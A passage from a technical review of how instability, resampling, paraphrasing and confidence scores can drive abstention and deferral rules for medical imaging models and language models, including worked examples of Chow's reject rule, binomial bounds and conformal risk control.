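Claude's original majority answer matched the label on 37 X-rays and differed from it on 27. A color change overturned 17 of the matching answers (46%) and 12 of the others (44%), so abstaining on unstable answers would have withheld correct and incorrect answers at nearly the same rate. Instability was a somewhat better signal of error for GPT-5.4, with color changes overturning 9 of 45 matching answers (20%) and 7 of the other 19 (37%). Software had extracted the labels from radiology reports, so some apparent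 errors may be errors in the labels.

Vohra and colleagues used both kinds of disagreement, from recoloring and from repetition, to rank the errors in one fixed set of answers, the first response to each gray image. Fixing the answers avoids the problem in the retinal benchmark, because neither score could benefit from better predictions. With six calls each, recoloring was reliably better than repetition in only 1 of the 12 combinations. This was Claude on the 50 medical questions, where the AURC was 0.135 for recoloring and 0.204 for repetition. The six answers to the gray image differed on only one of those questions, so repetition provided almost no information for ranking the errors.

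The models also output a confidence score with each answer. In all eight combinations involving medical images, this score, which took a single call, had a lower AURC than recoloring. None of the eight differences was large enough to rule out chance, and they are not independent, since all four models were tested on the same images. Still, recoloring took five extra calls and showed no advantage over the confidence score.

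### From an uncertainty map to a review decision

In segmentation, a doubt score for every pixel forms an uncertainty map, and someone must still decide which parts of the image a clinician should check. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, tested how much this second step matters. A network outlined blood vessels in 20 retinal photographs, and Maganti computed the doubt score *u* in two ways: from six flipped or rotated views and from 30 dropout runs. He combined each score with three rules:

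- The fixed rule defers every pixel above a single cut-off.
- The per-image rule defers the most doubtful quarter of each photograph.
- The weighted rule multiplies the doubt score by how close the prediction is to 50%.

With *p* as the average predicted probability that a pixel belongs to a vessel, the weighted score is

*s* = *u* (1 − 2|*p* − 0.5|)

Of two equally unstable pixels, one at *p* = 0.55 keeps 90% of its doubt score and one at *p* = 0.95 keeps only 10%. Before deferral, the error rate was 6.6% with dropout and 6.4% with augmentation. The last column of the table, calculated from Maganti's error rates, gives the share of all errors that were in the deferred pixels.

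| Doubt score | Rule | Pixels deferred | Error rate on the rest | Errors deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Fixed | 33% | 4.8% | 51% |
| Dropout | Per image | 25% | 3.8% | 57% |
| Dropout | Weighted | 11% | 3.4% | 54% |
| Augmentation | Fixed | 13% | 2.9% | 61% |
| Augmentation | Per image | 25% | 1.3% | 85% |
| Augmentation | Weighted | 12% | 2.9% | 60% |

Augmentation with the per-image rule reduced the error rate on accepted pixels the most, by 79.5%. But with augmentation, that rule also deferred about twice as many pixels as the other two, so the table does not show that it is better.

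For dropout, the weighting captured slightly more errors than the fixed rule while deferring a third as many pixels. It added information about how far each prediction was from 50%, which a single run would largely have supplied. The weighting improved augmentation little, perhaps because disagreement under augmentation was already concentrated at the edges of vessels, where predictions are near 50%.

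Maganti did not test how well single-run confidence alone separates wrong pixels from correct ones. Instead, Maganti assigned it a score of 0.5, equivalent to guessing, in the main results, where augmentation scored 0.88 and dropout 0.72. In a separate test in the same paper, dropout scored 0.84 with the same number of runs, which would make the gap between the two methods much smaller.

No clinician reviewed the deferred pixels. A quarter of a photograph at the size Maganti used is about 65,000 pixels, scattered along the vessels, and checking them one by one would be impractical. A usable system would have to group them into regions or flag the whole photograph. Maganti also warns that the most dangerous errors are thin vessels that the network confidently labels as background. Their labels stay the same under perturbation and their predicted probabilities are far from 50%, so all three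 rules accept them.

### Withholding whole images

Two recent studies deferred whole images and used confidence as the score. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, trained two networks to sort 917 images of cervical cells into normal and abnormal. Averaging the two networks' probabilities cut the AURC from 0.0045 for the better network to 0.0022, with no significant change in accuracy. The share of images they could accept before the first error rose from 18% to 73%.

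They never measured the spread between the networks, but disagreement still affected the result. If one network gives a probability of 95% and the other gives 15%, the average is 55%, and the image moves to the bottom of the confidence ranking. So an ensemble can help with abstention even if its spread is a poor doubt score. But the average was less well calibrated than the single network, and without abstention it missed 14 abnormal images, compared with the single network's 10.

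*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (Alshamlan, 2026) tests a rule for abstaining that needs no second network. A model that handles images and text classified 1,000 brain scan images and made 34 errors. The rule withheld a prediction if its confidence was low or its entropy was high, both calculated from a single run. It withheld 18 predictions, of which 12 were wrong, and so removed 35.3% of the errors. Withholding 18 at random would have removed fewer than one error on average. The error rate fell from 3.4% on all the images to 2.2% on the rest.

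With so few errors, the true share removed could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 52%. Alshamlan chose the cut-offs, a minimum confidence of 0.6 and a maximum entropy of 1.0, by trial, and acknowledges that there is no record of which images were used to choose them. If they included the 1,000 test images, the result is probably too optimistic. Nobody can now check how other cut-offs would have performed, because the study did not keep each image's predicted probabilities.

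## Does disagreement among a language model's answers reveal its medical errors?

A language model generates its words partly at random, so the same medical question can get different answers on different runs. A developer can test an answer's stability in three ways. Resampling repeats an identical prompt, so only the random sampling varies. Paraphrasing rewords the instructions. Editing changes the question or its answer options, for instance by reordering the options, adding an irrelevant detail such as the patient's religion, or deleting a fact. Deleting a fact may change the correct answer, so it does not count as a perturbation.

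An answer can be stable under one test and unstable under another. Vohra and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about chest X-rays hardly varied when they repeated the same query, but many answers changed when they recolored the images.

### What repeated answers add to a probability

On a multiple-choice question, sample consistency is the share of answers that pick the most common option. Semantic entropy groups the answers by option and also reflects how the minority answers are spread, but this rarely matters with so few options. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, a benchmark of 12 vision-language models (models that accept images as well as text), the two scores detected errors almost equally well for every model.

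Many models also report a probability for each word they write. If the answer begins with the option letter, repeated answers estimate the probability of that letter. A model that gives B a probability of 70% will pick B in about seven of ten plain samples, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. Reading the probability from a single run is faster and avoids this sampling error.

Common sampling settings lose even more information. The benchmark used a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens the probabilities, and nucleus sampling at 0.9, which keeps only the likeliest choices that together reach 90%. If just two options are plausible and the chosen one has probability *p*, the sharpened probability is

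*q* = *p*^(1/0.6) / [*p*^(1/0.6) + (1 − *p*)^(1/0.6)]

At *p* = 0.79, *q* reaches 0.9. The usual implementation applies the temperature first, so nucleus sampling then discards the other option and the model gives the same answer every time. Answers with probabilities of 80% and 99.9% would both be perfectly consistent, although the first should be wrong far more often if the probabilities are well calibrated.

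### Two benchmarks with different winners

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) nevertheless found that semantic entropy was the strongest score overall. They tested ten open models on 1,810 exam-style questions from 11 medical specialties, drawing ten answers to each question. They compared semantic entropy with the average probability of the words in the answer, the likelihood of the whole answer, and a certainty rating that the model gave in a second step. In a version run at a temperature of 1.0, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.90, depending on the model. The AUROC here measures how well a score separates wrong answers from correct ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They also cite earlier work on diagnosis and treatment questions in which agreement among samples did best, though with models that are now old.

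*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* reports a different result on 1,680 questions about medical images. The probability of the chosen option was among the best error detectors for 11 of the 12 models, and it had a higher AUROC than sample consistency for 10 of them. The table gives the AUROC of three scores for half of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Option probability | Average over the whole answer | Sample consistency |
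|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47% | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44% | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43% | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 39% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| MedGemma-27B | 39% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Molmo-7B | 34% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Even the best figure, 0.72, is modest. Measuring the option's probability takes only one run in principle, but the researchers drew ten answers per question for every method to make the comparison fair, so the published figures may be slightly better than a single run would give.

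### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict arises because the studies used different probabilities. Testoni and Calixto computed probabilities over the full answer rather than the option letter alone, so their scores also reflect how predictable the wording is. An invented example with two 40-word answers shows the effect. In the first answer, the option letter has a probability of 60% and every other word has 99%, for an average of 98.0%. In the second, the letter has 99% and every other word has 97%, for an average of 97.1%. The whole-answer score ranks the first answer as more certain, although its option letter is much less probable. In the image benchmark, the whole-answer average also did no better than sample consistency, with a higher AUROC for five models and a lower one for seven.

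The order of the options also affects the entropy. When a weak model has no basis for choosing, it might always pick the first option. Ten runs with the options in a fixed order would then give ten identical answers and zero entropy. If the options were shuffled before each run, its answers would vary, and with four options the entropy could approach 2 bits. Testoni and Calixto reshuffled the options for every sampled answer, so their semantic entropy combined resampling with a perturbation of the question. The image benchmark drew ten answers from each of up to four fixed orders. If it scored each order separately, as its description suggests, a model that habitually picked the first option would have appeared certain.

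This could explain why semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.87 for Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model that Testoni and Calixto tested, even though the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly at a temperature of 1.0. Its weak knowledge apparently led to scattered answers.

The models' accuracy also explains some of the difference. In the image benchmark, doubt scores usually worked best on the image types a model handled best. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right on 69% of the MRI questions, and its doubt scores worked best there. On endoscopy and tissue images, it was right only about a third of the time, and almost every score had an AUROC below 0.60. A hospital would most want a warning on those images. But accuracy can't explain all of the difference, since the small Llama model was no more accurate than many of the vision-language models.

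There is a stronger reason to resample reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Once a chain has led to option C, the probability of the letter C may be close to 100%, even if another run would have led to B. Because that probability is conditional on one chain, it doesn't show how the answer varies across chains, which resampling does.

Testoni and Calixto also tried to estimate uncertainty from the reasoning chain itself, which takes a single run. They measured its length and counted the questions in it and the occurrences of "Wait". They fitted a regression to these measures on 40% of the medical questions, then used it to predict which of the remaining answers were correct. For both reasoning models tested, it performed nearly as well as semantic entropy on the common specialties. Longer chains were associated with more errors in both models. With the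 other measures held constant, however, more uses of "Wait" predicted errors by DeepSeek-R1-70B but correct answers by s1.1-32B, so a hospital would have to refit the regression for each model using questions with known answers.

When a model picks a short answer from a fixed list, the probability it assigns to that option is therefore the better first choice of uncertainty signal, if the supplier provides it. The case for resampling is stronger when the model writes free text, reasons at length or comes without probabilities.

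### When the samples agree on the wrong answer

People can easily mistake high agreement among a model's answers for a high probability of being right. In *MedBayes-Lite*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025) sampled answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 200 questions from each of three medical collections and treated the level of agreement as the model's confidence. They measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into bins by confidence. The last column adds this error to the accuracy, which gives the average agreement if agreement exceeded accuracy in every bin.

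| Collection | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 52.5% | 0.445 | 97% |
| MedQA (licensing exam) | 68.5% | 0.307 | 99% |
| MedMCQA (entrance exam) | 49.5% | 0.484 | 98% |

The model was right on about half of the PubMedQA questions, but its answers to the same question almost always agreed. A hospital that accepted every answer with at least 80% agreement would have accepted nearly all of the errors. Hossain and colleagues used keywords such as drug names and "diagnosis" to class questions as high-severity, and they counted the model as confidently wrong on about 36% of those questions.

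Yet the model's uncertainty ranked its PubMedQA errors fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78. Agreement can be poorly calibrated and still rank answers well. For example, if agreement averaged 99% for correct answers and 94% for wrong ones, it would be a very poor estimate of accuracy but a useful way to order the cases. A developer with labeled questions could use a much stricter cut-off or convert agreement into a realistic probability, but neither would separate correct answers from wrong ones when every sample agreed.

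Asking the model to state its confidence lowered the calibration error in all three collections, to 0.167 on PubMedQA. Confident high-severity errors fell to 11% on PubMedQA but hardly changed on the two exam collections. The different prompt also raised PubMedQA accuracy from 52.5% to 65%. If the 200 questions were the same, at least 25 answers (one in eight) changed, though resampling had shown almost no sign that a new prompt would change so many.

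Testoni and Calixto provide some evidence on how many errors resampling could expose at best. They had three large models each answer 870 questions 20 times, with the options reshuffled. The table compares how often the majority answer was wrong with how often the correct answer never appeared among the 20 answers.

| Model | Majority answer wrong | Correct answer absent from all samples | Share of majority errors |
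|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.3% | 4.6% | 27% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 20.1% | 3.8% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 10.4% | 1.7% | 17% |

For roughly three quarters or more of the errors, at least one of the 20 answers was right. That is encouraging, but a rule for abstaining may not catch them all. If one answer is right and the other 19 are the same, agreement is still 95%, and many correct majority answers will also have 95% agreement.

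Agreement may become less informative as models improve, because more of the remaining errors may be ones the model repeats. Testoni and Calixto found that three OpenAI models were accurate and well calibrated, but that their semantic entropy sometimes distinguished wrong answers from right ones less well than that of much smaller open models. GPT-4.1's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across ten specialties, but these estimates are rough. For example, its 89% accuracy on 145 cardiology questions leaves only about 15 errors. On speech-language pathology, its accuracy was 31% and its AUROC was 0.50. Every other model did about as badly on those questions, so the questions or their answer key may be flawed.

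None of these results comes from a late-2026 model. The studies that measure disagreement between written answers used models from 2025 or earlier, except for the models that Vohra and colleagues tested on images.

### Rewording the instructions

Vendors, hospitals and individual teams all write their own instructions for the same model, and paraphrasing imitates this variation. Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested whether answers that stay the same after rewording are also the more confident ones. They gave MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, clinicians' requests with excerpts from patients' charts, and asked whether the chart supported each request. For each case they recorded how often three rewordings changed the answer, and the margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two possible answers.

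Answers that never flipped mostly had margins close to 1. Across all cases, though, the rank correlation between stability and margin was only 0.204 (*p* = 0.056). With at most 100 cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.4.

This weak link may mean that paraphrasing exposes a fragility the model's probabilities miss, which would make it a valuable second signal, or that the measurement is crude. Three rewordings allow only four possible flip rates, which alone weakens any correlation. Kolbeinsson and colleagues compared stability with the margin, not with whether each answer was right, so their result doesn't show whether flips under rewording identify errors.

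They did show that good instructions are not necessarily stable ones. With Llama 3 70B, prompts of similar accuracy had very different flip rates. They then built a search procedure in which a language model proposes new prompts, guided by examples of unstable and wrong answers. One version chose the prompt with the highest accuracy. The other gave equal weight to accuracy and stability:

Score = 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × flip rate

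The experiment tested both versions with three models on three tasks, using 50 examples per task. Including stability lowered the flip rate in eight of the nine model-task combinations, but accuracy also fell in seven. These four were chosen to show the range of results.

| Task and model | Flip rate, accuracy only | Flip rate, both goals | Accuracy, accuracy only | Accuracy, both goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
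| Chart supports request, Llama-4 Maverick | 31% | 4% | 63% | 53% |
| Answer is correct, GPT-OSS-20B | 45% | 26% | 58% | 53% |
| Answer is correct, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 2% | 68% | 65% |
| Multiple sclerosis subtype, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 8% | 83% | 84% |

Instability can miss most of a model's errors, as the first row shows. With the stabler prompt, Llama-4 Maverick was wrong on about 24 of the 50 examples. A flip rate of 3.6% over three rewordings amounts to five or six flips, so at least 18 of those wrong answers never changed. The search had made the model more consistent and its errors harder to find. A prompt that led the model to answer "yes" to every question would have a flip rate of zero.

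Stability is therefore a reasonable goal when a developer chooses between equally accurate prompts. Century Health, where Kolbeinsson and colleagues work, measures flip rates before it releases a new prompt or model and sends unstable prompts for further review. This check evaluates a prompt across all patients. After a developer selects a prompt for its stability, the flip rate is less useful for identifying the individual patients whose answers are wrong.

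### Changing what the question contains

The options for a clinical question don't always include the correct answer. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* tests how models handle this by using two "none of the above" versions of its questions, one with the correct option and one without it.

Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points when the correct answer was still available, but by 12.3 to 32.7 points when it was missing, because the models kept choosing one of the wrong options. Their uncertainty rarely rose to match. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy dropped from 42% to under 10%, while its answers became, if anything, slightly more consistent. A rule that abstains when samples disagree would have accepted most of these errors. The same problem could arise in practice if a system offered a doctor four likely diagnoses and the patient had a different condition.

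In the first version, more individual answers changed than the small fall in accuracy suggests. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy fell by 6.8 points, but about 25% of its originally correct answers became wrong, while some wrong answers became right. When the correct option was removed, the model failed to switch to "none" on about 60% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

The uncertainty of the original answer predicted which correct answers would turn wrong. The next table gives the AUROC for this prediction.

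| Model and score | "None" added | "None" replaces the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, option probability | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, sample consistency | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, option probability | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, sample consistency | 0.67 | 0.56 |

A developer could thus find many fragile answers from the original question alone. But the signal was weakest in the second column, where failures were most common. The comparison also covers only answers that were correct to begin with. It measures whether an answer is fragile, and a fragile answer may well be right.

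A good clinical model should ignore irrelevant additions to a question and respond to missing evidence. Hossain and colleagues found the reverse when they tested a much smaller type of language model, which scores the options directly, on 300 edited MedMCQA questions. They estimated the model's confidence by combining Monte Carlo dropout with a calibration step.

| Edit | Answers that flipped | Fall in confidence |
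|---|---|---|
| Add an irrelevant detail | 37% | 5.1 points |
| Add a contradictory symptom | 34% | 3.3 points |
| Remove key evidence | 19% | 1.5 points |
| Remove a laboratory value | 16% | 0.6 points |
| Alter a number | 14% | −0.1 points |

An irrelevant detail changed almost twice as many answers as removing key evidence did. Dropout may have caused some of these changes, since it introduces randomness even when the question stays the same. Still, the confidence score barely moved after any edit, and it did not move at all when a number was changed. Hossain and colleagues warn that this matters for drug doses and laboratory results, where one wrong digit can harm a patient.

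### Letting the model decline to answer

A developer can also give the model an explicit option to abstain, which avoids having to infer doubt from disagreement. *Knowing When to Abstain* tested this with incomplete exam questions. The model was right to abstain in 71% of the cases where it did so, but it abstained in only 13% of the cases where it should have.

A model that abstained at random would have been right about as often as the 71% precision reported here, because the human annotators considered abstention appropriate for 77.6% of the questions they labeled. The three percentages fit a sample of 49 questions, of which 38 called for abstention, and seven actual abstentions, of which five were appropriate. With only seven abstentions, the true precision could be almost anything from 30% to 95%. The low recall is better established, because the model failed to abstain on 33 of the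 38 questions that called for it.

Across the wider set of models, deleting essential facts had little effect on measured uncertainty, although it should have raised it. Offering the option to abstain raised it more. The researchers take this as evidence that an abstention option makes models more cautious, but part of the increase may occur because the extra option gives the model another answer to assign probability to. Larger models and step-by-step prompting brought little improvement, and turning on the built-in reasoning mode of Qwen models made them abstain slightly less often.

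An explicit option to abstain takes few resources and is easy for staff to understand, but these results make it a poor substitute for an external score, because a model that overlooks a missing fact can't be relied on to abstain when that fact is missing.

### Can one model expose a disagreement between several?

Resampling compares a model only with itself. Two models can each give the same answer ten times out of ten and still contradict each other, but a hospital that runs only one of them would see perfect consistency. The models may differ because of what each learned during training, which resampling doesn't change.

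In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a general-purpose language model predicted which seizure drugs doctors in Uganda had prescribed to children, based on the doctors' notes. Neurologists who read the model's reasoning traced its errors to Western prescribing habits that ignored local practice. A model with a strong tendency to follow those habits would probably recommend the same unsuitable drug on every run.

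To obtain useful disagreement, Rajesh and colleagues gave one model different prompts. They created these by first having the model propose three drug regimens for each visit in the records of 50 patients. A second call to the same model compared the regimens with the doctor's prescription and wrote down a possible lesson, and a third call worked recurring lessons into the prompt. They repeated this for 15 rounds and kept the five prompts that did best on separate patients.

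For a new visit, each prompt again returns three ranked regimens. The confidence in a regimen *y* is

*P*(*y*) = Σ *w*ₖ π(rank of *y* under prompt *k*)

where *w*ₖ is the weight of prompt *k* and π is 0.85 for a first choice, 0.11 for a second and 0.04 for a third. Suppose all five prompts have equal weight, three rank valproate first and two rank it second. The confidence in valproate is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.11, or about 55%. If all five ranked it first, it would be 85%.

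The system reached 95% precision on the half of cases with the highest confidence and 99% on the top quarter, and would pass the rest to a specialist. Combining the prompts also raised the share of first choices that matched the doctor's prescription, from 66% to 70% in one group of patients and from 73% to 75% in another. Each prompt contains different lessons about local prescribing, so the method is closer to a deep ensemble than to a test of paraphrases. It needs local prescriptions to learn from, and it counts a match with the treating doctor as correct even if the doctor made a mistake.

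## How is instability turned into a rule for abstaining?

A model that abstains on unstable predictions needs a cut-off, and the right cut-off depends on how much errors and reviews cost. Chow (1957) analyzed this choice for machines that read characters, giving separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. In the simplest version, which Rabanser sets out, a correct answer costs nothing and all errors cost the same. Chow's rule then tells the model to abstain if

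probability of error × cost of an error > cost of a review

If an error does ten times as much harm as a review, the model should abstain whenever its answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives the equivalent rule for confidence, which is that the model should abstain when its confidence is below one minus the ratio of a review's harm to an error's harm, or 90% here. A review's harm includes the clinician's time, the delay for the patient and the harm from any mistakes the clinician makes.

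This formula uses the probability of error, so the developer has to find out how often predictions with a given flip rate are wrong. This is done on held-out cases, which have known outcomes and were not used to build the model. The flip rate itself cannot be used as the probability, because a flip rate of 0.10 does not mean a 10% chance of error, and even a perfectly stable prediction can be wrong.

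### From flip rates to error rates

Suppose a developer reruns a model twenty times on each of 1,000 held-out cases, and the original prediction was wrong for 100 of them. The table groups these hypothetical cases by flip rate.

| Flip rate | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 24 | 4% |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 200 | 26 | 13% |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 120 | 24 | 20% |
| 0.35 or more | 80 | 26 | 33% |

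If the model abstains at flip rates of 0.20 and above, it withholds 200 predictions, 50 of them wrong. Coverage is 80%, and selective risk falls from 10% to 6.25% (50 errors in 800 cases). Reviewers would find an error in one of every four withheld cases, compared with one in ten if the developer had picked the cases at random. But the model still issues half of its wrong predictions, including 24 that never flipped.

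If an error counts as much as six reviews, Chow's limit is about 17%, and the model should abstain on exactly these 200 cases. If it counts as much as ten, the limit is 10%, and the model should also abstain on the second row. Those 200 extra reviews find only 26 errors, but that is about one in eight, still above the limit. If an error counts as much as thirty reviews, the limit is 3.3%. Even the perfectly stable cases exceed it, so the model should abstain on every case.

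Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct. Chow showed in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) that the error rate then follows from how often the system rejects cases at each cut-off, so a developer would not need the outcomes to estimate it. With flip rates, the developer does need them. Converting flip rates to error rates lets the developer read the cut-off as an error rate, but it does not improve the ranking. Rabanser proves that no recalibration that preserves the order of the scores can correct ranking mistakes. If the error rate does not rise with the flip rate, as Adejumobi and Adeniya found for their neural network, a single cut-off will not separate good predictions from bad ones.

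### Missed disease and false alarms

Missing a disease usually does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, a missed case as 9, and a review as 0.3. The first two values imply a decision threshold of 10%. The model should withhold a prediction of "healthy" if the chance of disease is above 0.3/9, or 3.3%. It should withhold a prediction of "ill" only if the chance that the patient is healthy is above 0.3/1, or 30%. It therefore abstains when the predicted risk is between 3.3% and 70%. If a review counts as 0.5 units, this range narrows to between 5.6% and 50%, and above 0.9 units the model should never abstain.

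A single cut-off on the flip rate does not account for this difference. In the example with 1,000 cases, the 200 reviews count as 60 units of harm. If all 50 errors they find are false alarms, the reviews prevent only 50 units of harm and are not worthwhile. If all 50 are missed cases, they prevent 450 units. A developer should therefore make separate tables of error rates for positive and negative predictions and choose a cut-off for each. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) also recommends a separate cut-off for each class, because Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. However, each table has fewer cases, and missed diseases may be too rare to give a reliable error rate.

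### Choosing a cut-off with a statistical guarantee

If a developer picks the loosest cut-off that keeps the error rate on held-out cases within a limit such as 5%, the error rate on new cases tends to exceed that limit, because the search favors cut-offs that did well by luck. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated this procedure with 200 held-out cases per trial. The error rate on new cases exceeded 5% in 49 to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were.

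A binomial bound corrects for this by replacing the observed error rate with an upper confidence limit. The usual choice is the Clopper-Pearson limit, the highest true error rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing so few errors. For 50 errors in 800 accepted cases, the limit is about 7.8%. A developer who had chosen that one cut-off beforehand could claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 8%, but not that it is below 7%.

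Very low error rates require many cases. The limit for reruns without a flip also applies to accepted cases without an error. Solved for *m*, the number of such cases needed to support an error rate below α, it becomes

*m* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

For an error rate below 1%, *m* is 299, so a developer needs about 300 accepted cases with no errors. One error raises the requirement to 473 cases, and two raise it to 628. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) similarly warned surgeons that an operation with no complications in 300 patients could still have a complication rate of 1%.

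These figures apply to a single cut-off. A developer who tries 20 cut-offs and keeps the best can apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of a mistake by the number of cut-offs tried. Each cut-off must then pass at 0.25%, which raises the number of error-free cases required from 299 to 597.

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, show how much this correction matters. Of the 5,037 alarms they used for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, 71% were false. Their system silences an alarm if it is probably false, keeps it if it is probably genuine, and refers the rest for review. They wanted at most 5% of the silenced alarms to be genuine. Choosing a cut-off on observed error alone broke this limit in two thirds of the runs. With a corrected bound and a search over 885 combinations of cut-offs, only 1 of 15 runs found a combination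 that passed. This rose to 8 of 15 when they first used separate data to pick a smaller set of candidates. They devised this second procedure after the first performed badly, so it needs confirmation on other data. They estimate that all 15 runs would pass with the full 885 combinations if they had about 4,000 labeled alarms for calibration instead of 1,555.

The bound also assumes that the cases are independent. *TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026), a study of which screening mammograms a program could dismiss without a radiologist, counts each woman once because her images are not independent. Four error-free images from each of 75 women therefore count as 75 cases, not 300, and only support an error rate below 3.9%. Twenty reruns for one patient likewise count as one case.

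#### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control limits the average error over repeated uses of the method instead of giving a confidence level for one particular calibration set. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, describes the original version. Applied to abstention, it chooses the loosest cut-off for which

(accepted errors + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where *n* is the number of calibration cases, including those on which the model abstains. The added 1 treats the next patient as if the model were certain to be wrong. In the example, 51/1,001 is 5.1%, so the cut-off at 0.20 just misses a limit of 5%. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) applies the method to agreement among a language model's sampled answers. It points out that a model that always abstains also satisfies the guarantee, so a developer has to report coverage as well.

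This limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all patients, not to selective risk. The original proof requires that a stricter cut-off never increases the measured loss. The number of accepted errors meets this condition, but selective risk can rise when the model abstains on correct predictions. Angelopoulos extends the method to selective risk by adding a penalty that depends on how far the cut-off moves in the ranking when one calibration case is left out. If the cut-off typically moves by at most five places among 1,000 cases, a 5% target becomes a guarantee of about 6%. This proof assumes that no two cases share a score, so flip rates would need a tie-breaker. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) adds a second cut-off that determines how many possible answers the model lists for each accepted case.

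#### What the guarantee assumes

Both methods assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. More precisely, the two must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new hospital or scanner can break this assumption and void the guarantee.

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies to patients overall. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns that a small group can exceed the limit while the majority stays well within it. This happened in the alarm study, where 16 of 213 silenced alarms with no usable pulse signal (7.5%) were genuine, compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) when all the signals were available. A separate guarantee for each group would need enough calibration cases in every group. Never silencing alarms that lack a usable pulse signal would be simpler and would add little work,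 since they made up only 6% of the alarms tested.

### Comparing four designs

| Design | When the model abstains | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off on instability | The flip rate is too high | Held-out cases with known outcomes | It accepts every stable error |
| Instability with confidence | A combined score is too high, or either score fails its own cut-off | More held-out cases if there are two cut-offs | Confidence alone may do as well |
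| Three tiers | The case fits neither automatic action | A limit on errors for each risky action | It has more cut-offs to justify |
| Learned gate | A second model predicts an error | Enough errors to train the second model | It may learn chance patterns |

A single cut-off on instability is the easiest rule to explain to staff, but when many cases share the same flip rate, a hospital has few cut-offs to choose from. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) notes the same problem with the confidence that models state about brain MRI. In the example, 600 cases have a flip rate of zero and an error rate of 4%, so selective risk is at least 4% at any cut-off that lets the model answer some cases.

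Confidence could rank those 600 cases. Maganti tested a weighted rule that combines instability with confidence on images of retinal blood vessels. When 10% of the pixels were deferred, dropout instability alone reduced the error rate on the rest by 14.7%, and the weighted rule with dropout reduced it by 38.6%. Maganti highlights the larger gap between 14.7% and the 43.2% that the weighted rule achieved with augmentation, but that comparison changes both the rule and the perturbation. Maganti didn't test confidence alone, so it isn't clear that instability contributed anything to the improvement.

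Adding a signal can make a rule worse. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on everyday photographs and tried to detect its errors using confidence, entropy, and each image's distance from typical members of its predicted class. Confidence and entropy together detected errors with an AUROC of 0.924, and adding distance lowered it to 0.881. With a 5% error limit and 250 calibration images, entropy alone allowed the model to answer for 71% of the test images, but no cut-off on the three-signal score met the limit. Syed and Yasaei also found that adding a learned score for signal quality did not help, partly because the second cut-off increased the number of candidate rules from 59 to 885. Neither study used a flip rate, but a flip rate with its own cut-off would need the same correction for the number of candidates.

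Three tiers make sense when the possible actions carry different risks. In the alarm study, only silencing an alarm can hide a dangerous rhythm, so Syed and Yasaei put the statistical limit on that action alone. In their main test, which included 137 genuine alarms, the version without the signal-quality score silenced about three quarters of the false alarms and between one and three genuine ones, depending on the random seed. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) also uses three outcomes (biopsy, no biopsy or review by a radiologist), with each policy fixed before testing. The middle tier can also involve less than a full review. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) proposes a system that requests a small correction from a clinician if that would probably settle the case,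 and otherwise defers.

#### DEGRE, a learned gate

A learned gate replaces the hand-written rule with a second model that predicts whether the first is wrong. *DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026) trained ensembles of three or five networks on twelve medical image collections, then trained a small network on held-out images to predict the ensemble's errors from its confidence and internal disagreement. It set the cut-off by targeting 99% accuracy on accepted images and a 5% rejection rate.

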